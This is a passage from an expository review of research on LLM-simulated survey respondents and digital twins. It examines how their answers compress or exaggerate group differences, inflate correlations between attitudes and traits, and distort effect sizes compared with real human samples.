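The Pew Research Center, a major American pollster, tested synthetic surveys in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Besides the exaggerated group differences mentioned earlier, they report that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal.

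A synthetic sample can be too unanimous without being extreme, as when 95% of respondents say they are "somewhat worried". The same survey can have near-unanimity on some questions and exaggerated group differences on others.

In the European data, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's on interest in politics were "quite interested", the second-highest of four options. Only 33% of people gave that answer. Another 20% of people said "not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of synthetic respondents. The differences between profiles were less than a third as large as among people. Even so, the persona explained 44% of the remaining variation in Gemini's answers and 41% in GPT-5-mini's, about twice the share among people. An effect size that divides by the spread would therefore be inflated on this question, even though the groups were closer together.

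Suchecki and Florès found the same bunching on most questions. The most popular option took 46% to 47% of the synthetic answers, compared with 30% of the human ones. Total variance was below the human level on nine of the 15 questions for Gemini and on 13 for GPT-5-mini. Variance would have risen if many synthetic respondents had moved to both ends of the scale. In the Lithuanian workplace study described earlier, models also used less of the scale than employees did.

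There were exceptions in which the models' answers varied more than people's. GPT-5-mini's did so on obedience and on loyalty to the country's leaders. Gemini's did so on those two questions, on all three about trust in others, and on whether immigrants make the country a better place to live. Most of the extra variation on these questions was associated with the persona. Answers can vary widely even when many of them are the same. On trust in people, Gemini's answers varied more than people's overall, although 43% of them fell on a single point of an eleven-point scale, compared with 19% of people's answers at their most common point.

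On this evidence, simulated respondents' individual answers are usually no more extreme than people's, and often less so. But variance and the share of the most popular answer measure extremity only indirectly. They would reveal a sample that had split towards both ends of the scale, but could miss one that had gathered at a single end. Ruling that out for a given question requires a count of the endpoint answers, like the one for political interest.

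### Noise in the human answers

Each person in these surveys answered each question once, and one answer isn't enough to separate lasting opinion from measurement error. The matched design can therefore show that synthetic samples lack most of the residual variation in human answers, but not how much of that missing variation reflects real differences between individuals.

Suchecki and Florès calculated how unreliable human answers would have to be for noise alone to explain why the persona predicts GPT-5-mini's answers so much better than people's. They first corrected the model's figure for variation between repeated calls, which is small compared with the differences between people with the same profile. For a typical question, human reliability would have to be 0.22, meaning that more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers was noise. If reliability were 0.70, the persona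 would still explain only 27% of the noise-free variation among people, compared with 88% in GPT-5-mini.

By the same reasoning, the banks result still holds. If the question about banks had a reliability of only 0.60, political views would explain 2.5% of the noise-free variation among people instead of 1.5%, compared with up to 67% for the models.

### Few models and particular prompts

Together, the European study and the one by Chen and colleagues cover six models, but not the newest. Suchecki and Florès collected their answers in October 2026 with a version of GPT-5-mini from August 2025. Newer models could behave differently, but the comparisons so far give little reason to expect that capability alone will help. With probability prompts on the American survey, the median index was 0.104 for Sonnet and 0.059 for the smaller Haiku. With single answers on the World Values Survey, it was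 0.136 for the larger Llama model and 0.030 for the smaller one. In each comparison, both models stood in for the same respondents, so the small-sample bias should affect them similarly. Suchecki and Florès also cite a Pew finding that more reasoning before the answer made little difference to how often synthetic respondents matched real ones.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested many more models, comparing 28 of them with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. They examined how strongly attitudes correlate with one another, which is closer to what the participation ratio measures than to the gaps between groups.

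The prompts also limit the European results. Suchecki and Florès wrote all of them in English, for respondents from 28 countries, and cast every persona as a consumer even when the question was about politics. They always put the 21 values last, directly before the question, which may have increased the weight the models gave them. In a separate experiment, they left the most influential facts out of GPT-5-mini's prompts, which provides some evidence about why the models rely on those facts.

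## Evidence that models also flatten people

An older criticism of synthetic respondents is that they are too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked models for 100 answers per demographic identity and compared them with real people's answers. The models' answers were less diverse for every group and every type of question. The models also overestimated how hard life is for members of a racial group, compared with what the members themselves reported. People outside the group tended to overestimate it too, but by less.

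A model can therefore make the members of a group too similar and still misplace the group as a whole. *Flattening within groups* means that people in the same group give answers that are too much alike. *Flattening between groups* means that the groups' average answers are too close together. They have opposite effects on Cohen's d, which divides the gap between groups by the spread within them:

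> synthetic d / human d = (synthetic gap / human gap) ÷ (synthetic spread / human spread)

The table uses invented numbers.

| | Gap | Spread | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Flattened within groups | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Flattened between groups | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Flattened equally in both ways | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

In the last row d is exactly right, although the gap and the spread have both shrunk by 60%.

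### Digital twins vary less than people

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies on digital twins and their human counterparts. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share a news article and the likelihood of applying for a job. On 154 of them, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's.

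The correlation between a twin's answer and its human's answer averaged only 0.197. That figure measures accuracy rather than flattening, because halving every twin's distance from the average would leave it unchanged. Peng and colleagues also report 75% accuracy, based on the distance between the two answers as a share of the scale. But random answers score 63% on this measure, and personas with only 14 demographic facts do about as well as the full twins.

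More detail did help to tell people apart. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographic facts to 0.56 with the full persona, while accuracy hardly changed. Across the studies, the full personas' answers varied more than the demographic personas' answers, but less than people's.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the mega-study and three other public datasets. For a typical question, the standard deviation of the synthetic answers was 63% of the human figure in the mega-study, 58% in an earlier twin dataset and 49% in a collection of 210 social science experiments. It was 99% in an American election survey, so even by this measure models don't always flatten answers.

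If simulated answers had 63% of the human spread, a small group difference would look about 1.6 times as large in Cohen's d, provided the gap between the groups kept its human size. If the gap shrank to less than 63% of the human one, d would be too small. Readers can't tell from the total spread which of these happened. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports a much smaller spread of well-being but a largely intact socioeconomic pattern, which suggests that effect sizes are inflated for that topic.

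### The individual differences that go missing

If the missing variation came only from careless answers, losing it would do little harm. The matched surveys couldn't show whether it did, because each person answered each question only once. But in one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues used, about 2,000 people answered 49 questions twice, roughly four weeks apart.

For every question, Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answer was above or below the human average. About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable from one occasion to the next. The digital twins explained 5.3% of the variation, about an eleventh of what a perfect predictor could explain. In the mega-study the figure was 4.4%, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

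These results also make measurement error a less convincing explanation for over-determination. Measurement error alone could account for GPT-5-mini's results on the European survey only if the reliability of a typical human answer were 0.22. Reliability in the retest was 0.61, though the retest used different questions and an American sample.

A good twin should reproduce some of the stable variation, because the persona predicts it. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much by training a ridge regression on the records behind the personas and on other participants' answers to the same questions. The regression explained 15.4% of the variation, nearly three times as much as the twins did. About 85% remains unexplained, and by this rough calculation a little over half of that (61.2 − 15.4 = 45.8 points) consists of lasting differences between people, even though the personas are very detailed.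 A more flexible model might predict some of these differences from the same records.

Most of these lasting differences are specific to particular questions. One person may dislike loyalty cards but have no objection to targeted advertising, and a general description of that person's character won't reveal this difference. Only 6.4 of the 61.2 points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The twins recovered about a third of that tendency, but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part.

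The models miss so much of this that when Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer using only the average of the other participants' answers, they were more accurate than the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. After additional training on people's answers, the twins' typical spread in the mega-study rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but they recovered less of the question-specific differences than before.

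### Groups that come out too similar

The strongest evidence of flattening between groups comes from *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026). The paper uses an American survey on economic inequality from Pew's regular panel and another on national identity and citizenship. Eleven open-weight models received 15 demographic facts about each respondent and eight of that person's other answers, then assigned a probability to each possible reply.

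Wang and colleagues then selected pairs of groups whose human members clearly differed in their answers, by at least five percentage points. In the typical model, the gap was about a fifth of its human size in both surveys. Cohen's d would therefore be too small unless the spread within groups had shrunk as much. A logistic regression given the same information, trained on other people's answers to the same question, recovered 74% of the gap in one survey and 55% in the other.

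White Americans were 20 percentage points more likely than Black Americans to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. A study based on those answers would report little or no racial difference.

The persona did affect the models' answers. In a further test, Wang and colleagues combined each respondent's earlier answers with the demographic profile of a randomly chosen person. Among real people, those earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The typical model's answers showed a 51-point gap when grouped by the income label in the prompt, but only a 2-point gap when grouped by the respondents' real incomes. A model can follow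 a label this closely and still produce too small a gap on other questions if it associates the label with the wrong opinion or with none.

A smaller commercial comparison found a similar loss of group differences. For *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026), Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that researches how people use products, asked 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents from a commercial platform to name the field that turns insights about people's needs into product recommendations. About 70% of the people and 84% of the synthetic respondents used a term related to UX, or user experience.

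Job role made a large difference among the real professionals. According to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written trade article about the comparison, 44% of real product managers used a UX term, compared with 93% of synthetic ones. This put real product managers well below the overall human figure and synthetic ones slightly above the overall synthetic figure.

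This is weaker evidence than a matched survey because the platform invented the profiles, sometimes reworded the question and conducted its survey as an interview. The article reports about a dozen different labels from the synthetic respondents and more than 50 from the people, but the sample of people was five times as large and would contain more rare answers anyway. The product managers' answers are harder to dismiss, since a difference in sample size alone wouldn't raise 44% to 93%.

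### What losing to the survey average means

Ratto's comparison covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models compressed some group differences, exaggerated others and were less accurate than the survey average.

Flattening alone can't explain that result. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group agree with a statement. The overall average of 50% is wrong by 10 points for each group. A model that predicts 55% and 45% understates the gap but is wrong by only 5 points, so it is more accurate than the average. If a model has the overall level right, it can be less accurate than the average only if it reverses the gap or makes it more than twice as large as the real one. If it has the overall level wrong, it can be less accurate whatever gap it predicts.

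Ratto's finding therefore shows that the models' group estimates are poor, but not that the models make groups too similar. The errors were largest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

### How both findings can be true of one model

Wang and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Smith and colleagues at Pew, who reported exaggerated differences between subgroups. Both teams drew on Pew's panel and gave models a demographic profile and earlier answers, but they used different questions and models, which could account for some of the disagreement.

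If a model puts gaps between groups on the wrong questions, whether it looks flat or polarised also depends on which questions a study selects. If men and women really differ by 20 points on one question and 2 points on another, and a model produces gaps of 2 and 20, its average gap is correct. Wang and colleagues' method would count only the first question and show severe flattening. Chen and colleagues also included questions on which groups barely differ, so they would count the second as a false division.

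Reversed gaps make the medians harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues record a gap of the right size but in the wrong direction as −1, so a median near zero can mean that the groups hardly differ in the model's answers or that some gaps are reversed and others aren't. On attitudes, the median for religious groups was 0.00. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so. Still, much of the flattening was real. For three in ten of the gaps, the groups differed by less than five points in the model's answers.

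### Topics, attributes and prompts

In the inequality survey, Wang and colleagues found that the typical model reproduced 76% of group differences in personal circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Income and age predict such circumstances fairly well, whereas attitudes vary more within every group.

Models don't consistently exaggerate group differences in circumstances and flatten those in attitudes. Ratto found that models erased group differences in circumstances, including access to services and other lived experience. Chen and colleagues found that models greatly exaggerated differences in attitudes, including views on gender roles and confidence in banks.

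The attribute being compared is a slightly better guide to whether models will exaggerate or flatten differences. In Chen and colleagues' study, models exaggerated differences by political views the most. In the inequality survey, differences by household income were 71% as large as among people, and in the survey on national identity, differences by ethnic origin almost disappeared. Results for race are mixed. Models nearly erased the racial gap over federal priorities, but Ratto reports that on some questions they exaggerated differences by race, as well as by sex and education.

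Results for countries also conflict. Chen and colleagues found that country explained too much of the variation in answers on nearly all 32 question–country combinations for three of their four models, although their small samples make chance inflation especially likely in country comparisons. By contrast, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that differences between cultures were too small. Asking in each country's own language noticeably changed the measured size of this underestimate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not for GPT-5.

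The eight earlier answers in Wang and colleagues' prompts don't seem to have caused the flattening. In a test without those answers, seven models given the demographic profile reproduced 40% of the clear group differences in the inequality survey, compared with 42% when the answers were included.

In the five model families that Wang and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of these differences. In several of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the larger model also over-determined answers more. Both results would follow if larger models respond more strongly to the persona, because that would restore some real differences but also enlarge false ones. Even the best models, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the differences in the inequality survey.

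No combination of topic, attribute and prompt reliably predicts the direction of the error. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a Korean study, found that personas matched the real order of demographic groups in 10 of 22 comparisons on a divisive environmental question, about as often as expected by chance. Personas aged 60 and over were the least likely to choose one of the options, at 32%. Among real people, 53% of that age group chose it, slightly more than the 49% of those aged 19 to 29.

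## Correlations between personality scores, beliefs and preferences

Synthetic samples sometimes overstate and sometimes understate differences between groups, but they usually overstate correlations between measures. Many researchers want to use synthetic samples to estimate these correlations, for example to learn whether anxious people also cope badly with stress, or whether people who believe a rumour also pass it on.

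### Nine questionnaires from one personality test

Liu and colleagues measured the exaggeration most directly, using personas built from 816 people's Big Five answers. The prompts presented each answer as a statement with a level of agreement, such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree". Both the people and the models completed nine questionnaires, which covered stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, discomfort with uncertainty, control of emotions, perceived risk and expectations of the future.

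The researchers correlated each Big Five trait with each of the other scales, once using people's answers and once using the model's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the synthetic correlations followed the human ones closely, with an R-squared of 0.92, but the slope was 1.42. The synthetic correlations were therefore in nearly the right order but about 42% too strong. A human correlation of 0.20 would appear as roughly 0.28, and a researcher who relied on the synthetic figure would recruit about 95 people for a study that needs 194.

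The slope was above 1 for all 12 versions of the seven models. Among the five models with published figures, it ranged from 1.38 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.62 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini's slope was nearly the same whether the model received the Big Five items in random order (1.41) or answered each item in a separate call (1.42).

Similarity in meaning between the items doesn't explain the result either. Liu and colleagues built a comparison program that predicted each scale only from how close its items were in meaning to the Big Five items. Its slope was 0.99, and its correlations fitted the human ones much less well (R-squared of 0.52).

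### Is the excess only missing human error?

Liu and colleagues regard the steeper slope as a kind of improvement because they think models filter out the human error that weakens correlations. As evidence, they report that Cronbach's alpha, which estimates a scale's reliability from how strongly its items correlate, averaged 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for people.

The attenuation formula gives the expected increase in the correlations from this difference in reliability. The Big Five scores are the same in both datasets because the personas contain people's own answers. When a Big Five trait is correlated with another scale, only the other scale becomes more reliable, so the correlation should rise by a factor of √(0.87/0.75), or about 8%. Correlations between two scales that the model answered should rise by a factor of 0.87/0.75, or 16%.

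| Correlations compared | Slope expected from the reliabilities | Slope observed for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A Big Five trait with another scale | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| Two of the other scales | 1.16 | 1.41 |

Both observed slopes are far steeper than expected, and they are too similar. If removing error from one scale multiplies the slope by some factor, removing it from two should multiply the slope by the square of that factor. So if cleaner answers had produced the 1.42 in the upper row, the lower row should show about 2.0. This calculation uses average reliabilities, and individual scales differ, but it's hard to see how error alone could produce both slopes.

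Alpha, however, reflects only errors that make a person's answers to the items of one scale inconsistent within one sitting. If someone has a bad day and answers every item more gloomily, alpha stays high. The reliability of human scores may therefore be lower than 0.75. If the model's answers contained no error, a human reliability of 0.71, which is quite plausible, would account for the slope between two model-answered scales. Accounting for the slope with the Big Five would require a reliability of 0.50, which is low for established questionnaires. A bad day also affects every questionnaire a person completes in that sitting, so it can make the human correlations stronger as well as weaker.

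A second calculation gives more support to Liu and colleagues' explanation. They corrected the human correlations for measurement error but not the synthetic ones, and the slopes then clustered around 1.0. The standard correction removes the error in both scales, including the Big Five. But the personas contain the Big Five answers, errors included, so a fair comparison would correct only the other scale. That would lower Gemini's slope from 1.42 to about 1.23 (1.42 × √0.75). By this calculation, human error accounts for a little under half of the excess over 1.0. The 8% estimate is lower because it also allows for inconsistency in the model's own answers.

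Liu and colleagues also looked at the 309 participants who had not rushed through any questionnaire. Correlations in this group were 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample. Careless answers weaken the human correlations, but leaving out the fastest participants closes only a small part of the gap.

### A regression exaggerates too

In their last test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to predictions from an ordinary linear regression trained on people's answers, rather than from a language model. The slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as the noise increased. Random noise weakens any correlation, so we can learn little about language models from the fall.

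The regression's initial slope is more informative. With little or no added noise, it was 1.55, steeper than Gemini's, even though a regression doesn't model how an ideal participant would answer. It predicts the average score of people with a given set of Big Five answers, so two people with the same answers receive the same prediction, even if their actual scores differ because of a careless response or a life event such as divorce.

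The size of the exaggeration follows from how well the regression predicts. If R is the correlation between its predictions and people's real scores, then

> correlation of prediction with trait = human correlation / R

With an R of 0.65, every correlation between a Big Five trait and the predicted scale is 1.54 times the human correlation. A language model that answers as the typical person with a given profile would exaggerate correlations in the same way. This explanation doesn't assume that the model has a special ability to filter out human error, and it is consistent with the retest data described earlier, in which the twins failed to reproduce lasting individual differences.

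Liu and colleagues report that the models with the steepest slopes also predicted individual people best, and they see this as a sign that the exaggeration is useful. Across five models and three versions of the prompt, the average correlation with people's real scores runs from 0.345 to 0.445, the slope runs from 1.33 to 1.65, and the correlation divided by the slope is always between 0.26 and 0.28. The ratio would be this constant if the models differed mainly in how erratically they answer, because random variation lowers both figures by the same factor. A steadier model would then predict people better and exaggerate more, without the exaggeration contributing to the accuracy.

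### Believing a claim and sharing it

People who believe a false claim are more likely to share it, but people also often share claims they don't believe. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) cites a study in which people judged 16% of the headlines inaccurate and shared them anyway. Some people share such claims for amusement, and others do so to show which side they are on.

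Choi and colleagues used three online surveys, one of 486 Americans about public health, one of 377 Americans about climate change, and one of 708 South Koreans about the politics of the pandemic. Participants rated how much they believed false or misleading claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them. The personas given to the models contained each participant's demographic facts, political and media habits, and details about the people they talk to. The models answered the belief and sharing questions in separate calls.

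The researchers then correlated belief with sharing. They also used regression to predict each one from the whole profile, and tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fit. The synthetic figures below come from the original prompt.

| Survey | Belief–sharing correlation, people | Synthetic | R-squared for belief, people | Synthetic | R-squared for sharing, people | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
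| Public health | 0.606 | 0.925 | 0.069 | 0.831 | 0.191 | 0.862 |
| Climate change | 0.418 | 0.956 | 0.102 | 0.759 | 0.205 | 0.752 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.342 | 0.749 | 0.228 | 0.740 | 0.042 | 0.580 |

Among the synthetic respondents in the two American surveys, believing a claim and sharing it are very strongly correlated. A researcher could conclude from this that correcting a false belief would also stop people from spreading it. Reordering the profile or replacing its individual answers with summary scores barely changed these correlations.

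The synthetic figures are somewhat too high because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of 13 model set-ups before running these analyses, which cancels out variation specific to each set-up. If half of the variation in one set-up's answers were shared by all 13 and the other half were specific to it, an R-squared of 0.83 for the average would correspond to about 0.45 for a single set-up. That is still more than six times the human value of 0.069.

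If random error in people's answers alone explained the belief–sharing correlations, the reliability of those answers would have to be about 0.66 in the health survey, 0.46 in the Korean survey and 0.44 in the climate survey. The health figure is believable, and the climate figure may be too, because that survey measured belief and sharing with only three two-option questions each. But random error can't fully explain the correlations when people knowingly share things they don't believe.

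The strangest result came from the South Korean question about whether people would share political rumours. The profile explained 58% of the variation in the synthetic answers, but those answers had a correlation of only 0.02 with the answers of the people they represented.

The exaggeration was also uneven. The synthetic answers depended much more than people's answers on trust in science, political leaning and social media use. Among people, personal networks, including how many people they talk to and how close they are, also helped to predict belief and sharing. Leaving these network measures out of the regression made its predictions of the synthetic answers little or no worse. A researcher using the synthetic data would therefore underestimate the link with personal networks and greatly overestimate the link with trust in science.

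### Constraint

Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how strongly a population's attitudes on different issues correlate. In each of the two invented samples below, 100 people say whether they support stricter gun laws and higher taxes on the rich, and exactly half support each policy.

| | Support both | Support only one | Support neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose constraint | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.20 |
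| Tight constraint | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 |

A pollster who reports each question separately would see no difference between these samples. But in the tightly constrained sample, a person's view on taxes can nearly always be predicted from their view on guns, while in the loosely constrained one, four in ten people give one liberal answer and one conservative answer.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue. Consistent ideologies are found mainly among people who follow politics closely. Later researchers attributed part of this inconsistency to measurement error in surveys, but they didn't overturn his general conclusion.

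Barrie and Cerina compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey and found that constraint across 52 attitudes was substantially higher in the synthetic samples than among people. They measured constraint in two ways. The first is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension, such as a left-right scale, can account for. With two issues, that share is (1 + r)/2, which is 60% in the loose sample (r = 0.2) and 90% in the tight one (r = 0.8). The second uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which equals 1 when the answers are unrelated and approaches 0 as each becomes predictable from the rest. With two issues, the determinant is 1 − r², which is 0.96 in the loose sample and 0.36 in the tight one.

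Barrie and Cerina then held the personas' demographic traits fixed, which reduced constraint far more in the synthetic samples than among people. The two-issue example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tight sample is half Democrats and half Republicans. Each Democrat supports each policy with a probability of 95%, each Republican with a probability of 5%, and nobody's answer to one question affects their answer to the other. The correlation is then about 0.8 in the whole sample but zero within either party. If the probabilities are instead 65% and 35%, an overall correlation of 0.20 falls to about 0.12 within the parties. Real people have other reasons to connect or separate the two issues that their party label doesn't capture.

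Human attitudes vary along one main dimension and several weaker ones. In Barrie and Cerina's comparison, the models also overemphasised the main dimension and lost some of the weaker ones. Together with the effect of holding traits fixed, this suggests that the models derive most opinions from the persona and a single scale between two political camps.

### How much tighter the attitudes are

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured the excess in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used three American surveys, including the 2024 General Social Survey, and gave each persona an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They then compared correlations between issues from different policy areas, such as climate policy and health care for veterans. The table shows the synthetic results as multiples of the human ones.

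| | Correlation between unrelated issues | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, three surveys | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.5 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B, three surveys | 2.0 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

When Bang and colleagues compared one half of the human respondents with the other in the same way, the correlations between unrelated issues differed by no more than 8%, so small samples don't explain these figures. The results also agree with those from the European survey described earlier, in which the typical correlation between two attitudes was nearly twice as strong in the models' answers as in people's.

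Party has such a large effect because the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times its human size, and because simulated members of the same party gave answers that were too similar. Party may be an unusually bad case, since models also exaggerated political views more than any other attribute in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Correlations between issues in the same policy area, which are already strong among people, were inflated less, to 1.2 to 2.4 times their human size.

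GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models, had the most rigid attitudes. However, it answered all 14 questions about a persona in a single call, so its earlier answers may have made its later ones more consistent with them. For the other two models, the researchers used the probabilities the models gave each option. Grouping questions did not change Gemini's slope in the personality study, but Gemini is a different model and that study used a different kind of questionnaire. The comparison between the three models is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them exaggerate.

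These results also count against the idea that models exaggerate only because they answer without random error. Bang and colleagues report that two answers drawn from the same persona agree less often than two answers from the same person on different occasions. The synthetic answers therefore contained more random variation than the human ones, which should have weakened the correlations between them. This argument is strongest for Qwen, because Gemma's answers varied less between draws. Yet Qwen's answers on unrelated issues still correlated at least 1.6 times as strongly as people's.

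### Scales that blur into one another

Psychological questionnaires often divide a broad topic into subscales. A work-performance questionnaire, for example, measures how well people do their core tasks separately from how much they help colleagues. If correlations in the simulated data are too strong, these distinctions can disappear.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which compares the correlations between items from two different subscales with the correlations between items from the same subscale. By the usual rule, a ratio above 0.85 means that the two subscales barely measure different things. Among the Lithuanian employees, 33% of subscale pairs exceeded this threshold, compared with an average of 67% across the 37 models. One model, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the human rate.

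The personas in that study contained eleven facts about the employee's background, job and workplace, but no questionnaire answers, so the overlap between subscales can't come from the model repeating trait scores it had been given. A single general factor, roughly how positive someone is about work, accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variation among items in the synthetic samples than in the human ones, depending on the questionnaire.

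Simulated responses also produced large errors in a standard analysis of cause and effect. Employees with a better attitude to organisational change are more engaged, and engaged employees rate their own performance higher. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimate this indirect effect of attitude on performance at 0.16 among people, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Responses from five AI models gave estimates between 0.69 and 1.19, four to seven times as large.

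Other models came much closer, and MiniMax M3 matched the human value almost exactly, though probably partly by luck. Each synthetic sample represented 100 of the 263 employees, and the real answers of those same 100 people missed the full sample's value by about 0.15. With so few respondents, sampling error can easily be nearly as large as the effect. An error of that size could create or hide an exact match, but it couldn't explain the difference between 0.16 and 1.19.

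Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also built synthetic employees without a language model. They used a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how strongly the answers correlate. They fitted it to data from the 163 employees whom the language models had not simulated. It scored 0.82 for overall similarity to the human data, about the same as the best language model's 0.81. On this measure, someone who already has 163 completed questionnaires gains little by using a language model.

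The models reproduced some of the structure. They matched the grouping of items in the work-performance questionnaire better than chance in all 30 cases where the analysis gave a usable result. For the work-engagement questionnaire, though, 10 of the 37 models did no better than a random matching of items.

In Zhang and Ma's study of digital twins, the Big Five inventory gave a similarly mixed result. The Gemma model's answers grouped the items into the expected five traits with every version of the persona. But more than half of the items differed significantly from the human data in how strongly they were linked to their trait, and the link was often stronger. Correlations between the Big Five and other scales were closest to the human pattern when the persona contained full information about the person or answers relevant to the traits, and further from it when the persona contained only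 demographic facts.

Stojanov used GPT-4o to simulate 177 people's answers on 91 psychological measures, with personas based on demographic facts either alone or combined with Big Five scores. With demographic facts alone, the synthetic answers varied much less than people's. Adding Big Five scores restored much of the missing variation but improved the match to individual people only modestly. Trait scores in the prompt can separate people who differ on those traits, but they can't supply the differences between people that those traits don't explain.

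### When the pattern itself is wrong

An exaggerated correlation still has the right sign. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) examined whether models also connect the right traits with each other. Three models completed the 100-item HEXACO inventory, which adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. They answered as invented personas. The prompt set each trait to high or low, or left it unspecified.

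All three models followed instructions about a single trait, but they differed in how they linked the traits. Feng and colleagues compared each model's table of correlations with that of 500 people from five countries and regions. The two tables correlated at 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B. The tables of the five human groups correlated with each other at only 0.56, so DeepSeek did reasonably well. GPT-4o-mini's correlations had the same sign as the human ones in 69% of cases, close to the 72% agreement between one human group and another.

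These figures describe the pattern of the correlations and ignore their overall strength, so they don't contradict the evidence of exaggeration. When a prompt raises or lowers one of a persona's traits, the others change too. Feng and colleagues compared these changes with the regression slopes among nearly 26,000 people. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error was 0.34 with "low" prompts and 0.69 with "high" ones, while for DeepSeek it was 0.30 and 0.37. With "high" prompts, none of the three models changed the other traits in a human-like direction overall, and GPT-4o-mini tended to change them in the opposite direction. A sample of invented "high" personas can therefore have the wrong pattern of correlations between traits, in addition to the inflation that comes from leaving out the middle of the scale.

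Models can also introduce false links between personality and background. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei and colleagues (2026) had models write personas from answers to a personality questionnaire. When the answers indicated the highest possible psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and aggression, several models made too many of the personas non-binary or LGBTQ+.

### Economic preferences

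The Global Preference Survey asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how patient, trusting and generous they are, how willing they are to take risks, and whether they return favours and punish unfair treatment. In a simulated version covering 74 of those countries, seven models answered as personas described only by age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill. The models answered one question per call, mostly in the local language, and one model also answered the whole survey in English.

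Within a single country, a model can tell these personas apart only by age, gender, region and cognitive skill. If its answers correlate positively with people's, it has linked those facts to the preference in broadly the right direction. The correlation was positive in 99% of country-model combinations for risk-taking, 97% for patience, 93% for altruism, and about 84% for the two questions about returning favours and punishing unfairness.

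For trust, by contrast, only 51% of the correlations were positive, about what would be expected by chance, and newer models were not better. GPT-3.5-turbo had a positive correlation in 63 of the 74 countries, but GPT-4o had one in only 16, so in most countries GPT-4o's more trusting personas tended to represent less trusting people.

These results show only the direction of the links, not whether they are too strong, because the simulation used rank correlations, which stay the same if a model doubles every difference between young and old. In one case there was no link to measure, because DeepSeek V3 gave every respondent in Botswana the same level of altruism.

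## Simulated experiments and the size of treatment effects

In a survey, a correlation can be too strong because the persona moves the answers too far. Experiments largely remove this source of error. The researcher randomly assigns the treatment, such as a persuasive message, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average in politics, age and personality. With synthetic respondents, a researcher can even use the same personas in both groups. The personas then shift both averages by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

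Cohen's d for a treatment can still be too large, either because the treatment moves the model's answers too much or because those answers vary too little within each condition. Over-determination alone inflates d only a little, since the variation that personas create stays within each condition and counts as ordinary spread. In the European survey described earlier, Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance and GPT-5-mini's had 62%. If a treatment moved answers like these by exactly the human amount, d would be about 7% too large for Gemini and 27% too large for GPT-5-mini. But many researchers first adjust for background facts such as age and party, which removes most of the variation in the synthetic answers and little of the variation in people's. After that adjustment, d would be 1.8 times the human value for Gemini and 2.3 times for GPT-5-mini.

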